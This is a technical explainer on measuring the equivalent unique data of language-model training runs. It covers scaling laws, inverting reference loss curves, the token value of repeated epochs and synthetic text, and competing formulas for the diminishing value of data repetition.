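# Measuring the effective data of a corpus: equivalent unique data and the comparison of training budgets

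## What does it mean to say that a training run was worth a given amount of unique data?

Equivalent unique data measures how much a language model learned from its training text. It is the amount of text, all different and read only once, that would have brought the same model to the same result. Researchers also call it effective data or effective tokens. They need it because developers now often train a model on the same text several times, or on text that another model wrote, and the amount of text processed is then a poor guide to how much there was to learn from.

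A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 study of the world's stock of text, uses the rule of thumb that one token corresponds to about 0.8 English words on average. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its N adjustable numbers) so that the token that does come next would have received a little more probability.

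The loss is a model's average prediction error, calculated by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token and averaging over all tokens. A loss of 2.8 corresponds to about the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Researchers who study repetition measure the loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training, because a model trained repeatedly on the same text can memorise it. Memorisation lowers the loss on the training text whether or not the model improves at predicting new text.

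"Training data" can mean two different counts. For text, the first is U, the number of unique tokens. Our World in Data (2026) explains this kind of count with someone learning to identify birds, for whom 100 different photos are 100 pieces of data, however often they review them. The second is D, the number of tokens processed, including repeats. An epoch is one complete pass over the data, so R epochs over the whole corpus give D = RU.

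Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, roughly two per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training on a repeated token therefore takes as much computation as training on a new one.

### The Chinchilla law

The standard description of how loss depends on model size and data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

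L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, E, α and β from the runs. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

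For C4, a filtered collection of web pages, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1488 and both exponents at 0.353. With these values, the predicted loss for a model with Chinchilla's size and token count is about 2.02, including about 0.08 from the model's finite size and about 0.08 from the finite data. Doubling the tokens would shrink the data term by about 22% and leave the other two terms unchanged, and each further doubling would lower the loss by less than the one before.

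The balance between the two penalties in this example reflects the law's best-known use, dividing a fixed computing budget between parameters and tokens. The usual ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run will train it on far more text.

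The law assumes that every token is fresh. Hoffmann and colleagues processed fewer tokens than their corpus held, so D and U were equal, and they could use the training loss as an estimate of the loss on new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, consider this assumption a limit on the law's usefulness when data is scarce. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, likewise describe the existing laws as calibrated for plentiful data and a single epoch. Someone who enters four passes over 10 billion tokens as D = 40 billion gets the predicted loss for 40 billion different tokens, which is too low. Several formulas now try to correct for this.

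### Why developers run short of fresh text

Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used all of it. There seems to be no newer estimate of the same kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still relies on those dates, and Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) still gives 300 trillion tokens as the amount of useful public text.

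Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens, the most quoted number for the supply of text, is an estimate of equivalent unique data rather than a plain count. The full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which Epoch has since revised, gives median raw amounts of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 510 trillion for the indexed web and 3,100 trillion for the whole web. To get from raw text to an effective stock, Epoch counted only text good enough to train on, then raised the estimate by a factor of two to five because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Without that last step, the figure would be between 60 and 150 trillion, so any uncertainty about the value of repetition also applies to it.

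Demand for training text is approaching these amounts. The developers of Qwen 3 0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which *Common Corpus* (2025) calculates is 3,000 times the Chinchilla recommendation. Most languages have long been short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian amounts to about 100 million tokens. A developer with more computing power than text can make the model larger, train on the same text again, or have another model rewrite the text into new training material.

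### Reading the curve backwards

Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, was trained for 4.25 epochs on its corpus, and its held-out loss kept falling throughout, so the later epochs helped. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the experiments included no comparison with a model trained for one epoch on unique data, so they don't show how much the repetition helped.

The missing piece is a reference curve: the losses of one model, trained by one recipe, after a single pass over increasing amounts of unique text. Normally one reads such a curve forwards, from an amount of data to a loss. To find the equivalent unique data of a run, one reads it backwards. Take the loss that the run reached, find the point on the curve with the same loss, and see how many unique tokens belong to it. That number is U_eq. Muennighoff and colleagues define their "effective data size" in the same way, as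 the unique data that would give the same value as the repeated data, and write it D′. (Their count of repeats begins after the first pass, so it equals R − 1.)

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose that a team trains the same model four times from scratch, with these results:

| Run | Unique tokens, U | Epochs, R | Tokens processed, D | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, small corpus | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion | 3.00 |
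| One pass, medium corpus | 20 billion | 1 | 20 billion | 2.90 |
| One pass, large corpus | 40 billion | 1 | 40 billion | 2.82 |
| Four passes, small corpus | 10 billion | 4 | 40 billion | 2.84 |

The first three runs give the reference curve. The fourth run's loss, 2.84, lies between the losses for 20 and 40 billion unique tokens. Going from 20 to 40 billion lowers the loss by 0.08, from 2.90 to 2.82, and the fourth run achieves 0.06 of that drop, or three quarters. Over a short stretch of the curve, each doubling of data lowers the loss by a roughly similar amount, so it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. Three quarters of a doubling from 20 billion is 20 × 2^0.75, or about 34 billion. The fourth run therefore processed 40 billion tokens, only 10 billion of them unique, and reached the same loss as a run on about 34 billion unique tokens would have.

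Researchers report such a result as a ratio in more than one way. Here the equivalent data is 3.4 times the unique data, a ratio that Lyu (2026), in a set of lecture slides, calls the effective reuse rate. The equivalent data is also 84% of the tokens processed, but that percentage overstates the value of repetition because it includes the first pass, in which every token was new. The token value η leaves out the first pass. The 30 billion repeated tokens were worth about 24 billion fresh ones, so η is about 0.8 fresh tokens per repeated token.

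Where there is a fitted formula, algebra can replace the interpolation. Solving the Chinchilla law for its data term gives

U_eq = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

with L the loss of the run under study. This is convenient, and riskier than it looks if the run lies far from those behind the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test on Hoffmann's original runs. The formula described them well when fitted to all of them. Fitted to the smaller runs and asked about larger ones, it did worse as the gap in compute widened.

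One can also make the same conversion into compute instead of unique data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* uses a scaling law fitted to runs without repetition to express the harm from repeated documents as an equivalent loss of compute.

### The same run against two baselines

Many papers compare a repeated run with a single other model instead of a whole curve, and the conclusion depends heavily on which model they choose. The data-matched baseline has the same size and sees the same unique tokens once. In the invented example, it is the first run, with a loss of 3.00. The four-epoch run used four times as much compute and reached a loss 0.16 lower without any new text, which looks like a clear success if the extra compute is ignored.

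The compute-matched baseline is the third run, which processes as many tokens as the repeated run, all of them fresh, and reaches a loss of 2.82. Against this baseline, repetition looks harmful, because both runs process 40 billion tokens with the same compute, but the repeated run's loss is 0.02 higher.

The two comparisons answer different practical questions. The data-matched baseline helps a team that cannot get more text decide whether to use spare compute on further passes. The compute-matched baseline helps a team decide whether more text would be worth paying for. U_eq places the run between the two baselines and converts the difference in loss into tokens, which have a price. In this example, a difference of only 0.02 corresponds to 6 billion tokens that someone would have to collect.

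Published results show the same split on a larger scale. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens and compared it with the same model trained once on 178 billion. In this compute-matched comparison, the model trained on repeated data had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher.

In another experiment, they held the data at 100 million unique tokens and increased the model size and the number of passes. A model of about 7 million parameters, the size the Chinchilla law recommends for one pass over that much text, reached a loss of 8.10, and the best model on the same text reached 3.72. The comparison is only loosely data-matched, because the better model was also much larger and took about 7,000 times the compute. A reader who saw only the second result might credit repetition for the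 gain and overlook how much came from the extra parameters.

### What the number depends on

In the example, 10 billion tokens used four times were worth 34 billion unique tokens, but that figure depends on the model, the training recipe and the test as well as the corpus. Changing any of these changes the reference curve or the repeated run's result, usually both.

The effect of repeating data depends partly on model size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports that repeating a moderately sized part of the corpus many times did more harm than repeating a large part a few times or a small part very often, and that the most harmful number of repeats shifted with the number of parameters. Corpus size may matter too. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues implies that the effective reuse rate is the same for small and large datasets. Lyu questions this and presents a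 theoretical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, in which larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times.

A run's equivalent unique data depends on the training recipe, including the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's weights and normally shrinks during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that partway through a long run, while the updates are still large, the loss is higher than in a run planned to end at that point. They say this partly explains an influential 2020 conclusion that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. A reference curve built from the early stages of one long run would make small amounts of fresh text look worse than they are, and so overstate the equivalent data of every run on repeated text compared with it.

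The measured worth of repeated text depends on the test. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens and reported benchmark scores on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the model scored 83.2 when all the tokens were different and 59.3 when it had made 44 passes over 1.25 billion tokens. By that test, the repeated text was worth far less than 55 billion unique tokens. On the first part of ANLI, a deliberately hard test of whether one statement follows from another, the scores were 0.4 and −0.6, a difference within the margins of error. Neither model had learned the task, so the ANLI scores cannot be used to distinguish 1.25 billion unique tokens from 55 billion.

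## How is the equivalent amount measured, and how precise is it?

The practice of using a loss curve to find how much data a given loss corresponds to comes from research on transfer, the help that training on one kind of text gives with another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained some models from scratch on Python code. They trained others on ordinary text first, then fine-tuned them on Python, meaning they continued the training on Python. They defined the effective data transferred as the additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the fine-tuned model's loss.

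If U is the Python that the fine-tuned model saw and U_eq is the Python that the from-scratch model needs, the effective data transferred is U_eq − U. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python (they counted characters, not tokens), it was about 1,000 times the Python in hand, or some 300 million characters. While Python was scarce, one formula described the results well:

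U_eq − U = k · U^a · N^b

For transfer from text to Python, k = 19,000, a = 0.18 and b = 0.38. In the 40-million-parameter case, the formula gives about 140 million characters, half of what the curve shows, so it is only a rough guide to a single case. Its exponents are more informative. Ten times as much Python raises the transferred amount by only half, so pretraining helps most when there is little Python. Because b is about twice a, making the model ten times larger raises the transferred amount about as much as using a hundred times as much Python.

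Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the transfer from web text to Python came from the text itself rather than from stray code in it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python, so the researchers mixed in a known 0.3%. If stray code had explained all of the transfer, the effective amount of data should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5.

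The transferred amount can also be negative. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models performed worse when pretrained than when trained from scratch. The team called this effect ossification.

Their reference curve differs from the one in this report only in that they trained the from-scratch models until further training stopped helping, which for code took between one and ten epochs. Their curve therefore includes the benefit of repetition, so its losses are lower and a run measured against it gets a smaller U_eq than it would against a single-pass curve. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss after fine-tuning directly to the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data, without the conversion.

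### The procedure

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, applied the same inversion to repeated text, using five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters. The measurement has four steps:

1. Train the reference curve, giving every run its own learning-rate schedule that finishes when the run finishes. Chai and Xiong made 12 single-pass runs per model size, from 0.3 to 300 tokens per parameter.
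2. Train the run under study: the same model and recipe, with R passes over U unique tokens.
3. Read U_eq off the curve, interpolating between the two nearest reference runs. Chai and Xiong draw a straight line between them with data and loss both on logarithmic scales.
4. Calculate the token value, η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U).

Step 3 fails if the run did worse than the shortest reference run. Chai and Xiong leave such runs out of their η values, including the 16-epoch runs at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. Repetition damaged these runs most, so the η values alone understate the harm from heavy repetition.

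Because the token value is an average over every repeated token, it can hide a useless eighth epoch if the second was useful. In another experiment that shows this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion unique tokens for different numbers of epochs. The losses are in bits per byte (bpb), the prediction error in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. The η values for two and four epochs are theirs, and the rest of the table follows from the same reference curve.

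| Epochs, R | Held-out loss (bpb) | U_eq (billion tokens) | η, average over all repeats | Value of each token added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0696 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0063 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.9791 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.0014 | 2.06 | 0.15 | −0.18 |

At eight epochs η is still positive, even though going from four epochs to eight made the model worse, by as much as losing 0.7 billion fresh tokens would have. η does not turn negative until 16 epochs, where the loss is 1.0885. A developer deciding whether to add another pass therefore needs the last column rather than η.

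### Other units, and how they disagree

Researchers also express this measurement in several other units, including the effective reuse rate, U_eq/U. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, require the repeated run and the single-pass run each to use its best learning rate when calculating this rate. In the table above, the effective reuse rate at four epochs is 2.77.

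Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, divide instead by the equivalent data of a rival method, plain repetition. The result is a multiplier over a baseline, and it says how many times more a method got out of the same corpus than repetition did. They read U_eq from average accuracy on nine benchmarks, not from loss. They also report a recovery ratio, which uses the scores directly:

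recovery ratio = (method's score − repetition's score) / (oracle's score − repetition's score)

The oracle is a model trained on far more unique text. A method scores 0% if it does no better than repetition and 100% if it matches the oracle.

The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in performance as a multiple of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for techniques that developers apply after training. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ performs without it, the gain is C′/C, provided that each model divides its compute optimally between parameters and data. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 was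 trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

The compute-equivalent gain can vary enormously with the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, at a factor of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain also need not equal a data multiplier. Training a model of fixed size on twice the text takes twice the compute, but a developer who can also enlarge the model can often reach the same loss with less compute.

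Two methods can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these units is used. Yu and Xiong trained a 400-million-parameter model with each method, starting from 0.8 billion unique tokens, until it stopped improving. MATES selects which documents to repeat, RePro adds rephrased copies, and SynPro, their own method, adds rephrased and reformatted text from a generator that they keep retraining. The η values in the table follow from their token counts.

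| Method | Tokens processed, D | U_eq | Multiplier | Recovery ratio | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 10.9 billion | 6.6 billion | 1.0 | 0% | 0.57 |
| MATES | 12.1 billion | 7.5 billion | 1.1 | 9% | 0.59 |
| RePro | 30.6 billion | 11.3 billion | 1.7 | 26% | 0.35 |
| SynPro | 48.0 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 | 79% | 0.71 |

RePro scores higher than MATES on the multiplier and the recovery ratio but lower on η, because it used two and a half times as many tokens to reach its larger total. A team that has run out of text but not compute should prefer RePro, while a team limited more by compute should prefer MATES, which got more from each token.

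The multiplier and the recovery ratio can also rank results differently. SynPro had a multiplier of 5.2 and a recovery ratio of 79% with the 400-million-parameter model, but 3.4 and 124% with a 2-billion-parameter model that had 4 billion unique tokens. The rankings differ because of the choice of oracle. The small model's oracle was trained on 48 billion unique tokens, 7.3 times the equivalent data of plain repetition, so full recovery required a multiplier of 7.3. The large model's oracle was trained on 69.9 billion, so full recovery required a multiplier of only 3.2. A recovery ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state how much data the oracle had.

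### What was a second epoch over 25 billion tokens worth?

Chai and Xiong also trained a model with about 59 million parameters for two epochs over 25 billion unique tokens. It reached a loss of 1.0308 bpb. The same model trained once on 50 billion fresh tokens reached 1.0296. A power law through four single-pass runs, on 6 to 50 billion tokens, puts the repeated run level with 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so

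η = (46.2 − 25) / (50 − 25) ≈ 0.85

The experiment estimates that a repeated token was worth 85% of a fresh one, but it cannot rule out that the two were worth the same. The two losses differ by only 0.0012, and Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 as too small to resolve. Shifting the repeated run's loss by 0.002 either way moves η between 0.63, which would mean that the second epoch lost more than a third of its worth, and 1.12, which would mean that repeated tokens were worth more than fresh ones.

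The uncertainty comes from the shape of the curve. With the model size fixed, the Chinchilla law reduces to a constant plus B/D^β, and its slope is

dL/dD = −βB / D^(1+β)

To convert a small error in loss, δL, into an error in data, divide by the steepness of the curve:

δD ≈ δL · D^(1+β) / (βB)

As the data grows, the loss curve flattens, so the same error in loss corresponds to a wider range of data. The proportional error in D is δL divided by the product of β and the data penalty B/D^β. With the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated for C4, the data penalty at 10 billion tokens is 0.44, and an error of 0.01 in loss shifts the equivalent data by about 6%. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Chinchilla, the penalty is 0.08 and the same error shifts the equivalent data by about 37%.

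The token value η is less precise than U_eq because its formula first subtracts the U tokens of the first pass. In a two-epoch run, half the tokens are repeats, so an error of 10% in U_eq becomes an error of nearly 0.2 in η. η is least precise at low epoch counts, where developers most want an answer.

The 59-million-parameter model had 25 billion tokens to learn from, which put it far out on the flat part of its curve. The range that Chai and Xiong report implies that doubling the fresh text from 25 to 50 billion tokens lowered the loss by only about 0.011. For a model of the same size with 1 billion unique tokens from a different corpus, doubling the fresh text lowered the loss by about 0.042, and variation of 0.002 to 0.004 between runs moved the second epoch's η by only about 0.07. Hernandez and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that their curves nearly overlapped where data was plentiful,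 so small variations in performance could have a large effect on the estimate.

### Noise in the runs and in the yardstick

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, end with slightly different losses. Chai and Xiong trained a 78-million-parameter model with three seeds. For each seed, they compared two epochs of training with training on fresh text. The extra loss from repetition ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003. They ran most of their other configurations only once.

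Using more seeds improves precision, and pairing the runs can improve it more. In some experiments, Chai and Xiong gave both runs in a pair the same initial parameters and data order and looked only at the difference between them, which cancels the noise they share. With six pairs, they measured a difference of 0.0039 between two ways of distributing repeats, with a 95% interval of 0.0033 to 0.0045. Unpaired single runs could not have measured such a small difference this precisely.

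Errors in the reference runs matter as much as errors in the run under study, and they are easier to overlook. In the series with 1 billion unique tokens, the 511-million-parameter model did worse after one epoch than the model half its size (1.0951 against 1.0837), although larger models did better everywhere else in the series. Because this result is one of the two points on the model's reference curve, the calculation gives η = 1.01 for the second epoch. If the point had been midway between those of the neighbouring model sizes, the same calculation would have given about 0.80.

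With so few reference runs, the assumed shape of the curve also matters. Chai and Xiong had fresh runs at both 1 and 4 billion tokens for only four of the eight models in that series, and they used a power law to interpolate between the two points. For the 59-million-parameter model, this gives η = 0.95 for the second epoch, but halving or doubling the exponent gives values from 0.76 to 1.05. A reference run at exactly D fresh tokens removes much of this uncertainty. They had such runs for the same model at 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, where a second epoch gave 98%, 95% and 100% of the improvement from doubling the fresh text. These percentages are shares of a loss difference, not token values, but they require no assumption about the curve.

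Estimates beyond the longest reference run require extrapolation. The upper value of η in the 25-billion-token example, 1.12, corresponds to 53 billion fresh tokens, but the longest reference run had 50 billion. Synthetic text raises this problem more often, because a method that beats its oracle is by definition beyond the end of the curve. Yu and Xiong credit SynPro's 2-billion-parameter model with 73.9 billion effective tokens, more than the 69.9 billion that its oracle saw. A straight line through the scores of plain repetition and the oracle, with data on a logarithmic scale, would give about 93 billion. The accuracies show that the model beat its oracle, but the margin in tokens depends mostly on how one extends the curve.

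### Measured curves and fitted laws

A dozen reference runs for every model size is expensive, and for the largest models nobody will pay for it. The alternative is to fit one law to single-pass runs of many sizes and invert that. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, did so for repeated and paraphrased text with models of 14 to 600 million parameters. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs. For each run with extra tokens, they then solved for the η that reproduces its loss:

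L = E + A/N^α + B / (U + η(D − U))^β

They expect this empirical η to fall between 0 and 1 but allow it to exceed 1, because any error in the fitted law affects it. If the law overestimates the loss on fresh text, an ordinary run on repeated text seems to do better than a run on fresh text.

With their published constants, this effect can be large. The law's typical error on single-pass runs is 0.043 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 4%. Suppose a model with 370 million parameters is trained for two epochs over 7.4 billion unique tokens, and the second epoch is exactly as good as fresh text. The law predicts a loss of about 2.75. If the actual loss is 4.3% higher, the inversion returns η = 0.34, and if it is 4.3% lower, η = 2.2. Averaging over many runs helps only to the extent that the law's errors are random. An error shared by all the runs at one model size or budget looks just like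 a real change in the value of repetition.

This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong, reading measured curves, find the opposite. When Chai and Xiong instead inverted a fitted law on their own runs, their trend disappeared. This is good evidence that the choice of method can change the answer, but it does not show which trend is right for other recipes. The two studies' recipes also differed, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, which holds parameters close to zero and limits overfitting, and Chai and Xiong used none.

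With η between 0 and 1, laws of this form also cannot describe a repeated run that ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Of Chai and Xiong's 80 repeated runs that had a single-pass run on the same unique tokens, 21 ended up worse. Fitting such a law to all the runs at once also distorted the reference curve for fresh text. The worst repeated runs pushed β from 0.19 to 1.04, and the fitted law then predicted a loss of 1.79 for a fresh run whose measured loss was 1.28. Anyone inverting such a law would do better to fit its curve for fresh text to fresh runs only.

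I would not draw the line between the two approaches too sharply, since the 25-billion-token example itself relies on a power law.

### Which runs does a fitted law need?

Inverting a law requires knowing how much of the loss comes from limited data and how much from limited model size. Researchers often train every model at the same number of tokens per parameter, commonly 20, so the two penalties shrink together. In the C4 law, for example, both exponents are 0.353, so at 20 tokens per parameter, A = 521 and B = 1488 give the same loss at every model size as A = 779 and B = 744. More runs at that ratio could not distinguish the two pairs. But if the first pair is correct, someone using the second would mistake a doubling of the data for a fivefold increase.

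Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse this weakness in general. The closer the two exponents are, the harder it is to separate the coefficients using runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio. They devised a test of whether a planned set of ratios is spread widely enough and applied it to 24 published sets of runs. Eleven passed, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues and of Muennighoff and colleagues. Three of the 13 that failed used only one ratio.

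They also trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, laws fitted to runs that varied model size and data independently of each other predicted new results better than laws fitted to runs at 12 fixed but closely spaced ratios. The advantage was much less clear in training results released by other groups, some from far larger models, where laws fitted to independently varied runs predicted better only about half the time.

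A measured curve for one model size avoids the problem, since the penalty for model size is the same at every point. The curve still has to extend from the U unique tokens of the most heavily repeated run to the D tokens of the longest run. Chai and Xiong added their shortest reference runs, at 0.3 to 3 tokens per parameter, to help cover this range. For a fitted law, Kricheli and colleagues recommend using two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters, with the runs divided evenly between them and spread over a range of model sizes. Ratios of 20 and 400 pass their test, but 20 and 100 fail it. The second pair is just adequate under a more exact calculation for their own ten model sizes, so they advise making that calculation before training anything.

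## Which formulas predict the value of repeated passes?

Reading U_eq off a reference curve requires a finished training run on repeated data. A developer who is still deciding how many passes to make needs a formula that predicts U_eq. The best-known one comes from Muennighoff and colleagues. Three teams revised it in 2026, and they disagree about whether repetition works better when text is scarce or when it is plentiful.

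### A fixed discount on every pass

Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each time a model trains on a token, it learns a fixed share of what the token still has to teach. Every pass is then worth a fraction q of the pass before it, and R passes over U unique tokens are worth

U_eq = U(1 + q + q² + … + q^(R−1))

The 1 stands for the first pass. The remaining terms form a geometric series with the sum q(1 − q^(R−1))/(1 − q). If we write R* for q/(1 − q), the repeats together are worth R*(1 − q^(R−1)) times the corpus, which approaches R* as the passes multiply. When q is close to 1, it is nearly equal to e^(−1/R*), and substituting that gives the published law:

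U_eq = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

The exponential form slightly overestimates the series it approximates. With q = 0.75, five passes are equivalent to 3.05 times the corpus under the series and 3.21 times under the exponential form.

R* sets both the ceiling, U(1 + R*), and the speed at which repeats lose value. After R* repeats, one more pass is worth 1/e, or 37%, of a fresh one. The team fitted R* = 15.4 to 182 runs on C4, with models of 7 million to 9 billion parameters and 1 to 500 epochs. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the law then gives:

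| Epochs, R | Tokens processed, D | U_eq | η, average over all repeats | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

However many passes follow, U_eq never exceeds 1,639 billion tokens.

That ceiling is much less certain than its precise value makes it look. The full law also discounts parameters. Once a model has more than about one parameter per 20 unique tokens, each extra parameter counts for less, at a rate set by a second constant, 5.3. Large models trained for many epochs on little text do badly, and either the surplus parameters or the repeats could account for this in the fit. Muennighoff and colleagues also report a version that discounts only the data, in which R* falls to 2.9. In another version, they fitted the exact series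 to both data and parameters and got q = 0.99, which corresponds to an R* of about 95. This version fits the runs slightly better than the published one, and the data-only version fits them slightly worse.

For four passes over 100 billion tokens, the three versions give 287, 373 and 394 billion equivalent tokens. For 40 passes, they give 392, 1,517 and 3,286 billion. The experiments therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about the value of the first few repeats, but very little about the maximum number of equivalent tokens a corpus could yield.

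### Where the four-epoch rule comes from

The rule that repeating data for four epochs does almost no harm is based on a separate set of runs in the same study. The team trained models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They kept that total fixed while reducing the amount of unique text, so that the models made between 1 and 44 passes over it. The 0.5% higher loss of the 8.7-billion-parameter model after four epochs comes from these runs. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores also barely fell at four epochs. Over 19 language tasks and five random seeds, it averaged 20.9 points after one pass, 20.6 after four, 19.7 after seven and 14.1 after 44.

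The loss curve is so flat at 178 billion tokens that a 0.5% difference in loss represents a large amount of data. With the C4 constants, the four-epoch run is equivalent to one on roughly 145 billion fresh tokens, so each of the 134 billion repeated tokens was worth about 0.75 of a fresh token. Constants that Lovelace and colleagues later fitted to the team's own runs give about 157 billion, or 0.84 per repeated token. Nobody would notice the difference in the finished model, but someone buying text would have to pay for another 20 to 30 billion tokens to close the gap.

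The rule comes from a compute-matched comparison and is not a recommendation to stop after four passes. A developer with no more fresh text can gain from many more passes. With only 100 million unique tokens, a model of 146 million parameters did best at 59 epochs.

### Why a discount cannot describe harm

Muennighoff and colleagues trained many models past the point where more passes or more parameters made them worse, but left most of those runs out of the fit. When they tried a formula that allows extra passes or parameters to increase the loss, they fitted 296 runs instead of 182. They also removed most of the runs that showed double descent, in which the loss rises with more passes and later falls again. In their smallest corpus, double descent occurred at around 200 passes.

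They left these runs out because they expected better regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) to turn the harm into a plateau, and because a developer who sees the loss rising can stop training. The alternative formula, in which the exponents α and β shrink with repetition, could predict an eventual rise in loss, but it did worse at what they cared about most because it let the gains from early repeats fade far too slowly.

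The discount law cannot fit those runs with any choice of constants. With η between 0 and 1, U_eq lies between U and D, so the law cannot predict a higher loss than that of one pass over the unique tokens.

The 21 runs by Chai and Xiong that exceeded this upper bound were the heavily repeated ones. They include every 16-epoch run with 20 or fewer tokens processed per parameter and four of the five 8-epoch runs at 5 tokens per parameter. The worst run's final loss was 3.21 bits per byte higher than that of its single-pass counterpart, and more than double it. The two runs outside these groups exceeded the bound by at most 0.02.

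The bound introduces little error when estimating the value of the first few passes. It matters when someone uses the law to choose among configurations, because the law always predicts at least a small benefit from another epoch and never predicts harm.

### A separate penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues drop the discount. They count repeated tokens in full and add a cost for overfitting:

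L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P(R − 1)N/U

To find this form, they fitted the Chinchilla law to single-pass runs, used it to predict the repeated runs as if every token were fresh, and examined the errors. The errors grew with the number of repeats, faster for larger models and smaller corpora. Their runs used FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. A longer version of the penalty lets each quantity have its own exponent:

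penalty = P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

The fitted δ is 1.7, so each further epoch does more damage than the one before.

The simple form, with one new constant (P = 0.023), explains 95% of the variance in the losses of repeated runs. The discount law, with R* refitted to the same runs, explains 58%. On the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, which go up to 64 epochs, the simple form explains 94% and the discount law 84%.

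Such a law still implies an equivalent amount of unique data. Setting the data term of a fresh run equal to the data term plus the penalty gives

U_eq = (D^−β + penalty/B)^(−1/β)

For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the published constants of the longer form give these values, compared here with the discount law at R* = 15.4:

| Epochs, R | Tokens processed, D | U_eq with the penalty | U_eq with the discount |
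|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 billion | 0.73 billion | 0.75 billion |
| 8 | 1.6 billion | 0.98 billion | 1.32 billion |
| 16 | 3.2 billion | 0.55 billion | 2.12 billion |

The two laws give nearly the same estimate at four epochs, but at 16 their estimates differ by a factor of nearly four. The penalty law predicts that this model does best at about eight epochs and a model twice its size at about five.

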